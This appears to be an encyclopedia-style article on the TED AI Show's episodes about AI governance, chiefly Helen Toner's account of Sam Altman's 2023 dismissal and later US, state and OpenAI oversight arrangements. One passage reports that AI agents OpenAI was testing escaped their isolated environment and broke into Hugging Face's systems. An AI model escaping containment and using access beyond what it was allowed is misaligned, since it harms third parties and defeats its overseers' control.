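# The TED AI Show and Bilawal Sidhu on AI Regulation and Governance

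## The show, its host and its episodes on policy

*The TED AI Show* is a podcast about artificial intelligence from TED, the non-profit known for its conferences and short recorded talks. The technologist Bilawal Sidhu hosted the show, which released its first episode on 21 May 2024 and its last original one on 21 January 2025. TED advertised it as conversations with experts, artists and journalists, on the premise that some predictions about AI are hype and others point to fundamental change. About half of the episodes relate to how societies should govern AI: who sets rules for the companies that build it, what those rules should cover, and whether countries can agree on any.

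Governments were only starting to answer those questions when the show began. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and US President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. The United Nations published a plan called *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024, midway through the show's run.

MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The TED AI Show* lists 37 entries in the podcast's feed: a trailer, 25 original episodes and 11 episodes from other podcasts. Eight of the borrowed episodes filled gaps during the original run, most of them in a summer break in July and August 2024. The other three came after the run ended. An episode of Vox's *Good Robot* and one from a cryptocurrency podcast by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz appeared in April 2025, and an episode of *TED Tech* about data centres followed almost fifteen months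 later, on 10 July 2026.

TED promised "a big update about season 2" in its description of the last original episode, in which Sidhu says farewell as host. In TED's transcript, Sidhu calls the episode the last of season one and announces a new role as guest curator, bringing technology speakers to TED's stage. He says listeners will next hear him as a guest rather than as host, but gives no date, theme or new presenter for a second season. By October 2026, no second season had appeared and the directory Play Podcasts had listed the show as "on hiatus or wound down". TED seems to have made no public statement on whether it cancelled the second season or let it lapse.

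Sidhu came to the subject by building things with the technology. TED introduces him as a creative technologist, and he worked on map data at Google before the podcast. In a 2023 TED talk he discussed neural radiance fields, which turn ordinary photographs into three-dimensional scenes. He has stayed involved with TED since the show ended, and TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) lists him among the speakers at its Vancouver conference on 14 April 2026. His background shows in the interviews, where he discusses technical detail as a peer with the mapping engineer Brian McClendon, the guest on the final episode, but asks about law and policy as a well-informed outsider.

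### How an episode works

The second episode, with the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, is the fullest example of the show's format. As a member of OpenAI's board, Toner voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Sidhu opens The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024) by telling the story himself, from OpenAI's founding as a non-profit in 2015 to Altman's dismissal and return and the departure of senior safety staff. Before Toner speaks, he also says the affair shows why trusting technology companies to govern themselves may go badly and why outside rules are necessary.

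Sidhu probably recorded this opening after the interview. In it, he says a resignation on 15 May 2024 happened the previous week, but Toner, in a post that Fortune (2024) reproduced when the episode was released, said the conversation took place a few weeks earlier. The view he gives there is therefore better read as a conclusion he drew from the interview than as a hypothesis he brought to it.

The interview starts with Toner's account of the dismissal, which made headlines, but most of it concerns policy more broadly, as Toner pointed out in the same post. Sidhu moves from familiar harms to remedies. He asks about facial recognition at a concert venue, a coffee shop whose cameras time its customers, and phone scams that use cloned voices, before asking whether laws can protect anyone. He later asks about large companies' influence on lawmakers and the difficulty of enforcement. Near the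 end, he asks Toner to describe a worst and a best future and to give advice to individuals.

After the guest leaves, Sidhu gives his own view. In this episode, he admits he had expected the guest to want as many laws as possible, but says the guest saw room for rules, for optimism about technology and for simply adapting. He then speaks directly to the technology industry, arguing that refusing to deal with government will only produce worse laws.

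The last element is a reply from the criticised side. Sidhu's team had sent Altman a transcript and invited a response. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, answered within hours, and Sidhu read his statement in full. This is fair practice, but Toner had no chance to respond to Taylor, and Sidhu did not comment on whether the statement answered her specific charges. Replies were not a fixed part of the show. Sidhu introduced the Toner episode as "a bit different", and the McClendon episode ends with a verdict and no reply.

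### Self-governance, regulation and open models

Sidhu said that hearing Toner's side of the story had made him think about the difference between governance and regulation. Guests on the show use "governance" loosely, for anything from a company's board to a United Nations framework.

*Self-governance* means the rules and oversight that a company sets for itself, through its board, safety processes or product policies. The show's main example is OpenAI's non-profit board, which was supposed to put the company's public mission ahead of profit and had the power to dismiss the chief executive. In a more everyday example, Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share AI models, has removed some models that it judged offensive or dangerous. No law required it to remove them, and a company can usually change this kind of policy when it likes.

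*Regulation* means binding rules that a government sets and enforces. Such rules need not mention AI. Toner noted that laws against discrimination already apply when an algorithm makes the decision. Regulations also vary greatly in how strict they are. Biden's executive order required developers of especially advanced systems to report certain information to the government, but not to get permission to build them. India issued an advisory requiring regulators to approve every AI model before its release there, then reversed it after a backlash.

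The distinction depends on who can change a rule and who can punish a breach. OpenAI's board could act against Altman, but it relied on him for much of its information about the company. An outside regulator has its own legal powers, though it may understand the technology less well.

An *open model* is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download, run and alter its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Guests often call such models "open source". The show's leading example is Llama, a family of free language models from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The models behind ChatGPT are closed. They stay on the company's servers, users send in requests, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. The developer of an open model gives up that control over every copy. A copy doesn't always need a data centre, either. McClendon said that a model with one billion parameters,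 or weights, can run on a phone.

Open models therefore make both kinds of oversight harder. A company's product policy does not bind someone who runs an altered copy at home, and a government would struggle to find that person. Sidhu asked Toner how anyone could enforce rules without monitoring every computer. Toner answered that there are many measures between anarchy and total surveillance, such as action by the websites that distribute models and the platforms that spread their output.

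### The policy episodes

Thirteen of the 25 original episodes bear on policy. Together they last a little over nine hours. The table gives each guest's position in brief. Most come from TED's episode descriptions, which MyPodcastData reproduces. Toner's comes from the transcript. TED's description of the first episode gives no position for Sam Gregory, so his entry relies on WITNESS's *Sam Gregory on AI and Trust at TED Democracy* (2023), which summarises a talk he gave the year before the episode. Ian Bremmer's entry follows a machine summary of the video version, TED's *The UN Is Speaking Up About AI* (2024).

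| Date | Guest | Position | Question at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | Sam Gregory, head of the human rights group WITNESS | Systems, not individual users, should carry the burden of detecting fakes | How can people trust what they see? |
| 28 May 2024 | Helen Toner, policy researcher and former OpenAI board member | Companies need outside rules, beginning with better information for governments | Can AI companies govern themselves? |
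| 11 June 2024 | Patrick Lin, technology ethicist | Technology alone will not fix bias | Who decides which values AI upholds? |
| 9 July 2024 | Gary Marcus, AI sceptic | Hype may distract society from building the AI it wants | How far should anyone believe the industry's claims? |
| 10 September 2024 | Nita Farahany, ethicist | People need a right to "cognitive liberty" | Who may collect and use brain data? |
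| 17 September 2024 | Vittoria Elliott, journalist at *WIRED* | The United States can learn from elections elsewhere | What is AI doing to elections? |
| 19 September 2024 | Ian Bremmer, political scientist | AI needs global governance | What can the United Nations do? |
| 15 October 2024 | Ragavan Srinivasan, Meta | Presents Meta's case for releasing Llama freely | Do the benefits of an open model outweigh its risks? |
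| 22 October 2024 | Hilke Schellmann, journalist | Hiring tools need transparency, regulation and oversight | Should software decide who gets a job? |
| 29 October 2024 | Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face | Open development can challenge existing powers | Who should control AI models? |
| 5 November 2024 | Kathleen Fisher, DARPA | National security needs a strategy for both AI's uses and its dangers | How should the military use AI? |
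| 19 November 2024 | Justin Maier and Maxfield Hulker, Civitai | Open communities need boundaries, with some room for adult content | What should a platform for open image models allow? |
| 17 December 2024 | Victor Riparbelli, Synthesia | Strict company rules and media literacy can limit misuse | Who may make a digital copy of a person? |

The figure of 52 per cent depends on a generous reading of "policy". Going by TED's descriptions, only the Toner and Bremmer episodes are mainly about rule-making by public authorities. Marcus's episode is mainly about what AI can do, and Riparbelli's is about a commercial product and its safeguards. The twelve episodes outside the table cover art, game characters, therapy, programming, education, weather, search engines, film dubbing, a trial of ChatGPT's voice mode, robots, consciousness and maps. The weather episode includes an argument over geoengineering,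 but that concerns governing the climate, not AI.

Nine of the thirteen policy episodes came out between September and December 2024. TED normally released the show on Tuesdays, but it tied Bremmer's episode to the news and released it on a Thursday, just after the United Nations had published its plan. All thirteen came out before the US administration changed in January 2025, so when guests describe American policy, they mean Biden's.

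### Who was invited and who was missing

The full episode list, including borrowed episodes, contains no legislator, no head of a regulator, no guest speaking for China and no official of an AI safety institute (a government body that tests and measures advanced AI systems, usually without power to ban them). The only serving government official is Fisher, an office director at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops technology for the US military and does not regulate companies. Bremmer comes closest to an official voice on international rules. He belonged to the United Nations' advisory panel on AI, as GZERO Media's *United Nations* notes, so he was discussing a report from his own panel.

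Founders, executives and other staff of technology companies are far more common, appearing in twelve of the 25 original episodes, including four in the table. But the only statement on behalf of OpenAI or Anthropic, two of the leading developers, is Taylor's written one.

These gaps limit what the conversations can establish. Toner said the typical Senate staffer handles technology alongside trade, veterans' affairs, agriculture and education, and therefore needs outside help. The description is plausible, and Sidhu repeated it in his verdict, but no senator or staffer came on the show to dispute it or explain how Congress copes. The coverage of China has the same limitation. Sidhu's fullest conversation about Chinese competition was a stage interview with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt in April 2025, which took place outside the podcast and again gave an American view.

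Some guests probably came through TED's network. Toner, Gregory and Farahany have all given TED talks, and Sidhu first heard Toner's story at the 2024 TED conference. Sidhu's career in technology may explain the number of founders among the guests. It is unknown whether TED also invited officials who declined.

### What survives of the conversations

Toner's episode has the fullest public record of the policy episodes. Two services have made machine transcripts of it, but only the one on the podcast app Metacast is complete. That transcript needs to be used with care because it does not label the speakers, spells the host's name in several ways, and turns what must be a "crack NSA cell" of hackers into "a crack in a say-sell". Metacast also has machine transcripts of the Gregory and Bremmer episodes. TED's transcript of the McClendon episode is cleaner and names each speaker, though that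 conversation has little to do with regulation.

For the other ten policy episodes, the record consists mainly of summaries, although TED's descriptions of most of them direct readers to a transcript page. StationLM's *Get every episode of The TED AI Show analyzed* provides a machine analysis of four episodes, including Riparbelli's. For Lin, Marcus, Farahany, Elliott, Srinivasan, Schellmann, Wolf, Fisher and the Civitai founders, the main source is TED's description, usually a single paragraph. These descriptions are not always careful; the one about Civitai misspells the company's name. They are reliable enough for identifying the guest and the subject, but they are weaker evidence of a guest's arguments than a transcript would be, because TED wrote them to attract listeners.

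## Whether AI companies can govern themselves

OpenAI's non-profit board was there to protect the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is generally smarter than humans, benefits everyone. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for its research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit has always controlled the subsidiary.

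To protect the mission, the directors needed to know what the company was about to release, how it checked its systems for danger, and whether any director stood to gain from a decision. But the outside directors had other jobs. Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre, and Adam D'Angelo ran the website Quora. In *Helen Toner*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Toner said board members are generally badly placed to judge a company's culture because they don't work alongside its staff. She told Sidhu that Altman was the board's main source of information about the company.

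### Toner's account of the dismissal

Toner told Sidhu that Altman had obstructed the board for years by withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. She said she could not share every example, but gave four.

The best-known claim, that the directors learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter, may also be the weakest. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, later replied in *The Economist* that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for more than eight months. If nobody at the company expected it to be a sensation, Altman had less reason to alert the board.

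Toner also said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, while he presented himself as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal financial stake. That explanation doesn't address why the directors didn't know. OpenAI ended his ownership of the fund in April 2024.

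In the example closest to the board's purpose, Toner said Altman had several times given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked or what needed to change. She gave no dates or documents in the episode, so the charge is hard for an outsider to check.

Toner's last example was a dispute over a research paper she had co-written for policymakers. Sidhu said the paper seemed to criticize OpenAI and be kinder to its competitor Anthropic, and that it appeared while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI's use of data. Toner said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, presented the paper as the point at which the conflict reached a crisis. But Toner told Sidhu that the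 press had overplayed the paper's importance, and that the directors were already seriously discussing firing Altman by late October 2023.

A series of conversations that month with two executives seems to have mattered more. Toner said they described a toxic atmosphere, used the phrase "psychological abuse" and told the board that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company to AGI. They saw no point in giving him feedback because they did not believe he would change. They also sent screenshots and other documents. After several weeks of discussion, four directors decided to replace him. They told almost nobody except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

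OpenAI's board announced on 17 November 2023 that it had dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said the following Monday that it would hire him, and many employees threatened to follow him. OpenAI reinstated him a day later, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Toner gave Sidhu three reasons for the reversal:

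- Employees heard that they had only two options: Altman's immediate return with a board of his choosing, or the destruction of the company. Some were about to make a lot of money from a sale of shares, while others cared about their colleagues and their work.
- People who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to say so, since he might return and retaliate.
- Altman had faced similar trouble before. Toner cited press reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator had dismissed him, and that managers at his first company, Loopt, had twice asked its board to do the same.

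The last point is an argument that the directors were right about Altman, but it explains little about why he came back. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, also disputed it later that week, publicly denying that the firm had fired Altman.

### OpenAI's reply

Taylor's statement relied on a review by the law firm WilmerHale for a committee of the new board. WilmerHale found that the old board's decision had not come from concerns about product safety, security, the speed of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors, customers and partners. Taylor added that more than 95 per cent of employees had asked for Altman to be reinstated and the old board to resign.

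The list of rejected motives omits the one Toner gave, that Altman had misled the board itself. Someone could accept every finding Taylor cited and still believe her. Taylor did not mention the Startup Fund, the research paper, the executives' complaints or how the board learned of ChatGPT. The finding about safety is closest to one of her charges, but she had complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, not of a dangerous product. OpenAI's summary of the review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman, which is close to what Toner told Sidhu.

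Taylor and Summers went further in *The Economist*, writing that WilmerHale had interviewed dozens of people, including Toner, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They also said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. This directly addresses his candour, but it describes his conduct towards a different board after the crisis.

The 95 per cent figure shows how little support the directors had, but not why employees signed. Toner had already offered an explanation consistent with that figure, and two years later someone who had signed provided evidence for her explanation.

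### The testimony of 2026

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competitor, sued the company and Altman for abandoning its non-profit mission. Several participants in the 2023 crisis testified under oath at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, reported Toner's video testimony that the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than any single cause. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

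On the podcast, Toner had not named the two executives, but they were probably Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. RTÉ reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive with her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

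Sutskever also explained that he later signed the employees' letter supporting Altman's return because he was trying to save the company from destruction. At least one person, then, signed for the reason Toner had described rather than out of confidence in Altman.

Altman denied the central charge. He testified, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours because he had sued too late, without ruling on their merits. The trial testimony considerably strengthens Toner's account of the executives' complaints, but her charge about safety processes still rests mostly on her word.

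### From one board to all companies

Sidhu's general lesson from the affair was that "we need external rules and regulations", though he added that it is a balance. One failure is weak evidence for a rule about a whole industry, unless there is a reason to treat the case as special.

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another of the four directors, had offered such a reason two days before the episode in *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board* (2024). They argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, which had a charitable mission and a board with a mandate to protect that mission. They concluded that because self-governance had failed even there, it cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit at any company, and governments must start building effective rules.

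This is a reasonable form of argument, but OpenAI may not have been the best possible case. Its board had an unusual mandate but only ordinary access to information. Directors with their own investigators, or with a protected way for staff to report concerns, might have acted earlier and explained themselves better. The role of profit is also less clear than the essay implies. Most of what Toner told Sidhu is about Altman's honesty, and money comes up mainly in the share sale that gave employees a reason to want him back.

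The affair shows that a board can have the legal power to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to enforce the decision. A chapter of the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* (2025) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit even if they restrain their shareholders, because nothing restrains their other stakeholders. The events of 2023 fit that argument well, since employees and a business partner reversed the board's decision without any shareholder vote.

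Even if self-governance always failed, it would not follow that regulation works. A regulator also has to learn what is happening inside a company, usually from the company. But it can demand answers by law, and employees cannot force it to resign. A commentary in Fortune (2026) after the trial argued that Congress could not write laws fast enough to govern AI even at its best, and that companies had filled the gap with their own safety policies. If so, much of AI governance will depend on self-governance for some time, however unreliable it is. The modest form of Sidhu's inference, that company rules need an outside check, still holds. The affair provides little evidence about what that check should be, and Toner's proposals, which start with giving governments better information, rest on other arguments.

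### Product rules at Synthesia and Civitai

Two later episodes dealt with a more everyday kind of self-governance, in which a company decides what customers may do with its product. Synthesia makes videos in which a digital presenter, sometimes a copy of a real person, speaks a script. Its chief executive, Victor Riparbelli, argued for strict company rules that start from consent, so Synthesia will not copy anyone who has not agreed to it.

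Civitai is a website where people share open models for making images. Its founders, Justin Maier and Maxfield Hulker, wanted looser boundaries that left some room for adult content.

Synthesia has much more control over how people use its product than Civitai does. Synthesia generates videos on its own service, so it can refuse a script or close an account. Civitai can remove a model from its website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. Its rules therefore limit how easily people can find a model more than they limit what people do with it.

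Civitai's rules changed substantially within a year. In May 2025, it banned models and images depicting real people, largely because of pressure from the payment companies it depended on. No regulator had ordered this particular ban. The case complicates Sidhu's choice between company rules and government rules, because a supplier can also force a company to change its rules, and that supplier may not have the public interest in mind. It is unclear how far Synthesia has changed its rules since the episode.

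### OpenAI's board after the restructuring

State governments have since turned part of OpenAI's self-governance into formal commitments. When the company restructured in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and they obtained conditions. The non-profit is now the OpenAI Foundation. The business is a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a stated mission and consider interests beyond its shareholders'. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest.

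The foundation's control does not depend on the size of that stake. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), a special class of shares gives the foundation's board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that those directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests on safety and security matters. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

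On paper this is a stronger position than Toner's board had, but most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a condition that at least two directors sit only on the foundation's board within a year. OpenAI met it in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for the US government. He and Zico Kolter, the head of the safety committee, are the only two of the foundation's eleven directors who are not on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, judges that this meets the minimum requirement but not its intent.

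There is some evidence that the safety committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not resisted. A September assessment by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, reported this testimony but also found no public sign that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

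OpenAI's safety committee may therefore still not be told what it needs to know. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

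Not For Private Gain also compared two of OpenAI's safety policies. In the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, the company commits to stop developing a model further once it reaches a "critical" level of danger. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, omits that commitment. Breaking the newer framework can bring penalties under Californian law. The comparison supports Sidhu's concern about voluntary promises, but it also suggests a weakness in his remedy, because a company may promise less when it writes the document that the law enforces.

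David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years. In an essay in *The Atlantic*, he called for the rigour of a nuclear plant and wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", as The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reported. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then fixing problems guarantees periodic failures, which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures. Robinson's complaint differs from Toner's, which was that a chief executive kept information from the board. The way of working he described could cause harm even if the board knew everything.

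In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They can talk to employees and have a procedure for resolving disputes. The scheme could give outsiders evidence that does not come through the chief executive, though it is a pilot that OpenAI set up itself.

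## What governments should regulate, and how

Helen Toner learned on OpenAI's board that the people overseeing an AI company depend on it for information, and her proposals for government start from that problem. On The TED AI Show, she judged each use of AI by how much harm a mistake does and whether anyone already has the power to deal with it, rather than asking for a single law. She didn't mind how Spotify chose her songs, since a bad playlist hurts nobody. But software that helps decide who gets a loan, a house or parole has to work well, and people need a way to question the results that affect them.

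### Existing law and adaptation

Toner thought that existing regulators could handle many of these uses, though they might need more staff or slightly different powers to investigate and penalise. She mentioned the agencies that enforce discrimination law, the banking regulators and the Department of Transportation, which deals with self-driving cars.

The approach relies on both regulators who know their industries and a government that wants to enforce the law. In April 2025, President Donald Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a neutral-looking practice disadvantages one group. Algorithms often discriminate this way. A hiring tool that isn't given an applicant's sex can still mark applicants down for career breaks, which are more common among mothers. Trump's order left the statutes in place, and individuals and states can still sue, but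 applicants can no longer count on much federal help.

Toner expected people to adapt to other harms. She described phone scams with cloned voices as the latest of many waves of fraud, and predicted that most people would recognise them within five years. In the meantime, she advised listeners to warn their parents and stop using voice recognition for bank accounts. She expected video scams to be next, and mentioned a man who lost money after a conference call on which everyone else was AI-generated. This was probably the Hong Kong case that cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million.

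People can adapt while governments regulate. The Federal Communications Commission had already ruled in February 2024 that US restrictions on robocalls cover cloned voices. Waiting for people to learn also leaves the early victims unprotected. Toner later developed a more active version of the adaptation idea, called "adaptation buffers", which she discussed on The Cognitive Revolution in 2025. A buffer is the time between when an advanced model first gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes cheap and widespread. Governments and companies can use this time to prepare, for instance by repairing vulnerable software.

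### Facial recognition at Madison Square Garden

Sidhu's example of a harm closer to home was how MSG Entertainment, which owns Madison Square Garden in New York, used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing it. The system compared visitors' faces with photographs of the lawyers, and guards stopped anyone who matched. In 2022 they turned away Kelly Conlon, who had no part in her firm's case and was taking her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a show at another of the company's venues.

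Toner said that technology often makes an existing practice much faster and cheaper. A neighbour could always see someone misbehave and tell the police. A security camera lets the police check afterwards, and a camera with facial recognition can check everyone all the time. Together these steps change how people live, even though none of them changes what happens in principle. The Garden's ban was practical only because software could recognise every lawyer at dozens of firms, since no guard could have memorised all their faces.

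Toner wanted policymakers to ask how people use facial recognition, what happens when it fails, and whether anyone harmed can challenge the result, rather than prohibit it altogether. As an example of police use, she cited a woman who was arrested when eight months pregnant and had contractions in a cell, and said officers had relied only on a false match. If this was Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit, as seems likely, the account is slightly wrong, because the victim of the crime had also picked out Woodruff's photograph. That identification was weak evidence, since the software had already selected someone who resembled the suspect. In 2024 Detroit agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a photo line-up that came straight from one. Toner favours this kind of rule, which lets police use the software but limits what they may do with it.

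Toner wanted tighter limits on private companies, but said she was not a lawyer and did not know whether the Garden's ban was legal. New York City requires businesses to put up a sign if they collect face data and forbids them to sell it. In May 2024 a federal judge dismissed a lawsuit brought under that law against MSG Entertainment, because using the data to exclude people was not the kind of transaction the law prohibited. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before scanning a person's face.

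When Sidhu asked how a coffee shop could legally time its customers, Toner answered that the United States has no federal privacy laws. It lacks a general one but has narrower laws, for example for medical records and children's data online. She mentioned a new effort in Congress that might succeed, presumably the American Privacy Rights Act. The bill went no further after a House committee cancelled its vote on it in June 2024.

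### Reporting to government and measuring AI

Toner told Sidhu that AI is hard to regulate for three reasons:

- It has so many uses that lawmakers struggle to see what it is and whom it affects.
- It changes quickly, and policymakers do not work like software developers, who can keep revising a product.
- Experts disagree about where it is going. Ask five of them, she said, and you get five different answers, often very confident ones.

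She thought the disagreement was the biggest obstacle, because lawmakers cannot tell whom to believe. In her talk *How to Govern AI* (2024), she noted that even experts say they do not understand the technology. She was therefore most excited about policies that would give governments better information.

President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any known model had used at the time. They had to report on the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests.

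Officials who learned of a dangerous model this way would have needed some other legal authority to stop it, and they would have been relying on the company's own tests. The threshold was based on computing power, which is only a rough guide to danger, though it spared small companies the paperwork.

Toner's other priority was the science of measurement, because researchers are bad at judging how capable an AI system is and comparing it with others. AI safety institutes do some of this work for governments, such as testing whether a company's model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. In August 2024 the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. The agreements were voluntary, and the institute could not block a release. But it could give the government evidence independent of the company, which a reporting requirement alone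 cannot do.

### What happened to the proposals

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule for regular reports but had not completed it.

The measurement work lasted longer. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It still tests models under voluntary agreements, but concentrates on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and also assesses foreign systems. Britain had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That institute still covers weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but no longer covers bias or freedom of speech. Both changes moved the institutes away from the everyday harms Toner had begun with, such as unfair loan decisions.

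Toner was unsure how much of the Trump administration's wider AI action plan would happen. In Axios' *Helen Toner on the AI risk "you could not really talk about"* (2025), she pointed out that two important White House officials, Dean Ball and Lynne Parker, had left, so it was unclear who would coordinate the agencies.

California has since adopted a similar reporting duty. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks. Penalties reach $1 million per violation. Like Biden's order, the act does not require approval before release, but it does more to protect staff, who had been an important source of information for OpenAI's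 board. New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027.

The federal government has mostly tried to limit such state rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though a president cannot repeal them. The White House followed in March 2026 with nonbinding recommendations for Congress. *Lessons from America's AI policy* (Mahmood, 2026) described their philosophy as holding that regulation should not impede competitiveness. The Take It Down Act of 2025 does bind companies, but it covers a much narrower problem. It requires websites to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request.

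Britain has also held back from passing a general AI law. In a House of Lords debate in June, Lord Holmes, a Conservative, asked the government what it thought of the case for an AI bill covering all sectors (Hansard, 2026).

### What other guests wanted

In The TED AI Show's *How AI is changing who gets hired* (2024), Hilke Schellmann calls for oversight of hiring tools, which fits Toner's idea of regulating particular uses. New York City already requires a yearly independent bias audit of some hiring software. The requirement covers only tools that weigh heavily in the decision, so an employer can avoid it by concluding that its software merely assists. Illinois took a broader approach by amending its civil rights law. Since January 2026, employers there may not use AI in ways that discriminate and must tell people when they use it in employment decisions.

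Nita Farahany was less willing to wait for evidence. In The TED AI Show's *Can AI read your mind?* (2024), she discussed brain data, which sensors in earbuds and headsets can collect. She said these devices could infer moods and simple commands but not yet read continuous thought. She asked for international recognition of "cognitive liberty", a person's right to self-determination over their own brain and mental experiences. She then wanted national laws to give employees a right to mental privacy and protect students from monitoring of their mental activity.

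Farahany argued for moving early because rights are much harder to win back than to establish at the start. She thought individual consent would not be enough, because once most people share their data, others come under pressure to do the same. She compared this with her students, nearly all of whom let their friends track their location. This is a good reason to legislate before a product becomes common, but doing so carries the risk Toner described of writing rules for a technology nobody can yet predict. Some of what Farahany wanted has happened. California added neural data to its privacy law in September 2024, and UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted a nonbinding global standard in November 2025.

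Sidhu closed that episode by putting more of the burden on individuals. He urged listeners to value their personal data more and wondered whether a society without secrets might be inevitable. Farahany had also advised people to buy only from companies that explain what they do with the data, but she wanted this in addition to legal rights.

Sam Gregory wanted the companies that make AI tools to share responsibility for deepfakes with the websites that spread them. Responding to proposals in India, he said governments could not regulate AI "by only regulating intermediaries" and called for transparency at every stage, as quoted in WITNESS's *News and Events*. Vittoria Elliott discussed what the United States could learn from other countries in 2024, when more than 50 held elections, but MyPodcastData mentions no specific law she supported. American lawmakers also have less freedom to regulate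 deepfakes than lawmakers in many other countries. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one because it restricted free speech and the other because federal law protects websites from liability for users' posts.

Gary Marcus made the strongest demand for government control, though not on Sidhu's show. In GZERO Media's *Regulating AI*, he argued that every country should have an AI agency, and that companies should have to make a safety case before releasing a system widely, as drug makers do. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quoted his complaint that companies expect the public to absorb the harm from their products "without them paying a nickel".

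Marcus and Toner disagree about what to do while nobody knows how dangerous a system is. Under a reporting duty, the company can go ahead unless the government finds a reason to stop it and has the power to do so. Under Marcus's proposal, the company must first show that its product is safe. His approach protects the public better if the tests are good. But if measurement is as poor as Toner said, an agency might approve dangerous systems and reject harmless ones.

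### Sidhu's verdict

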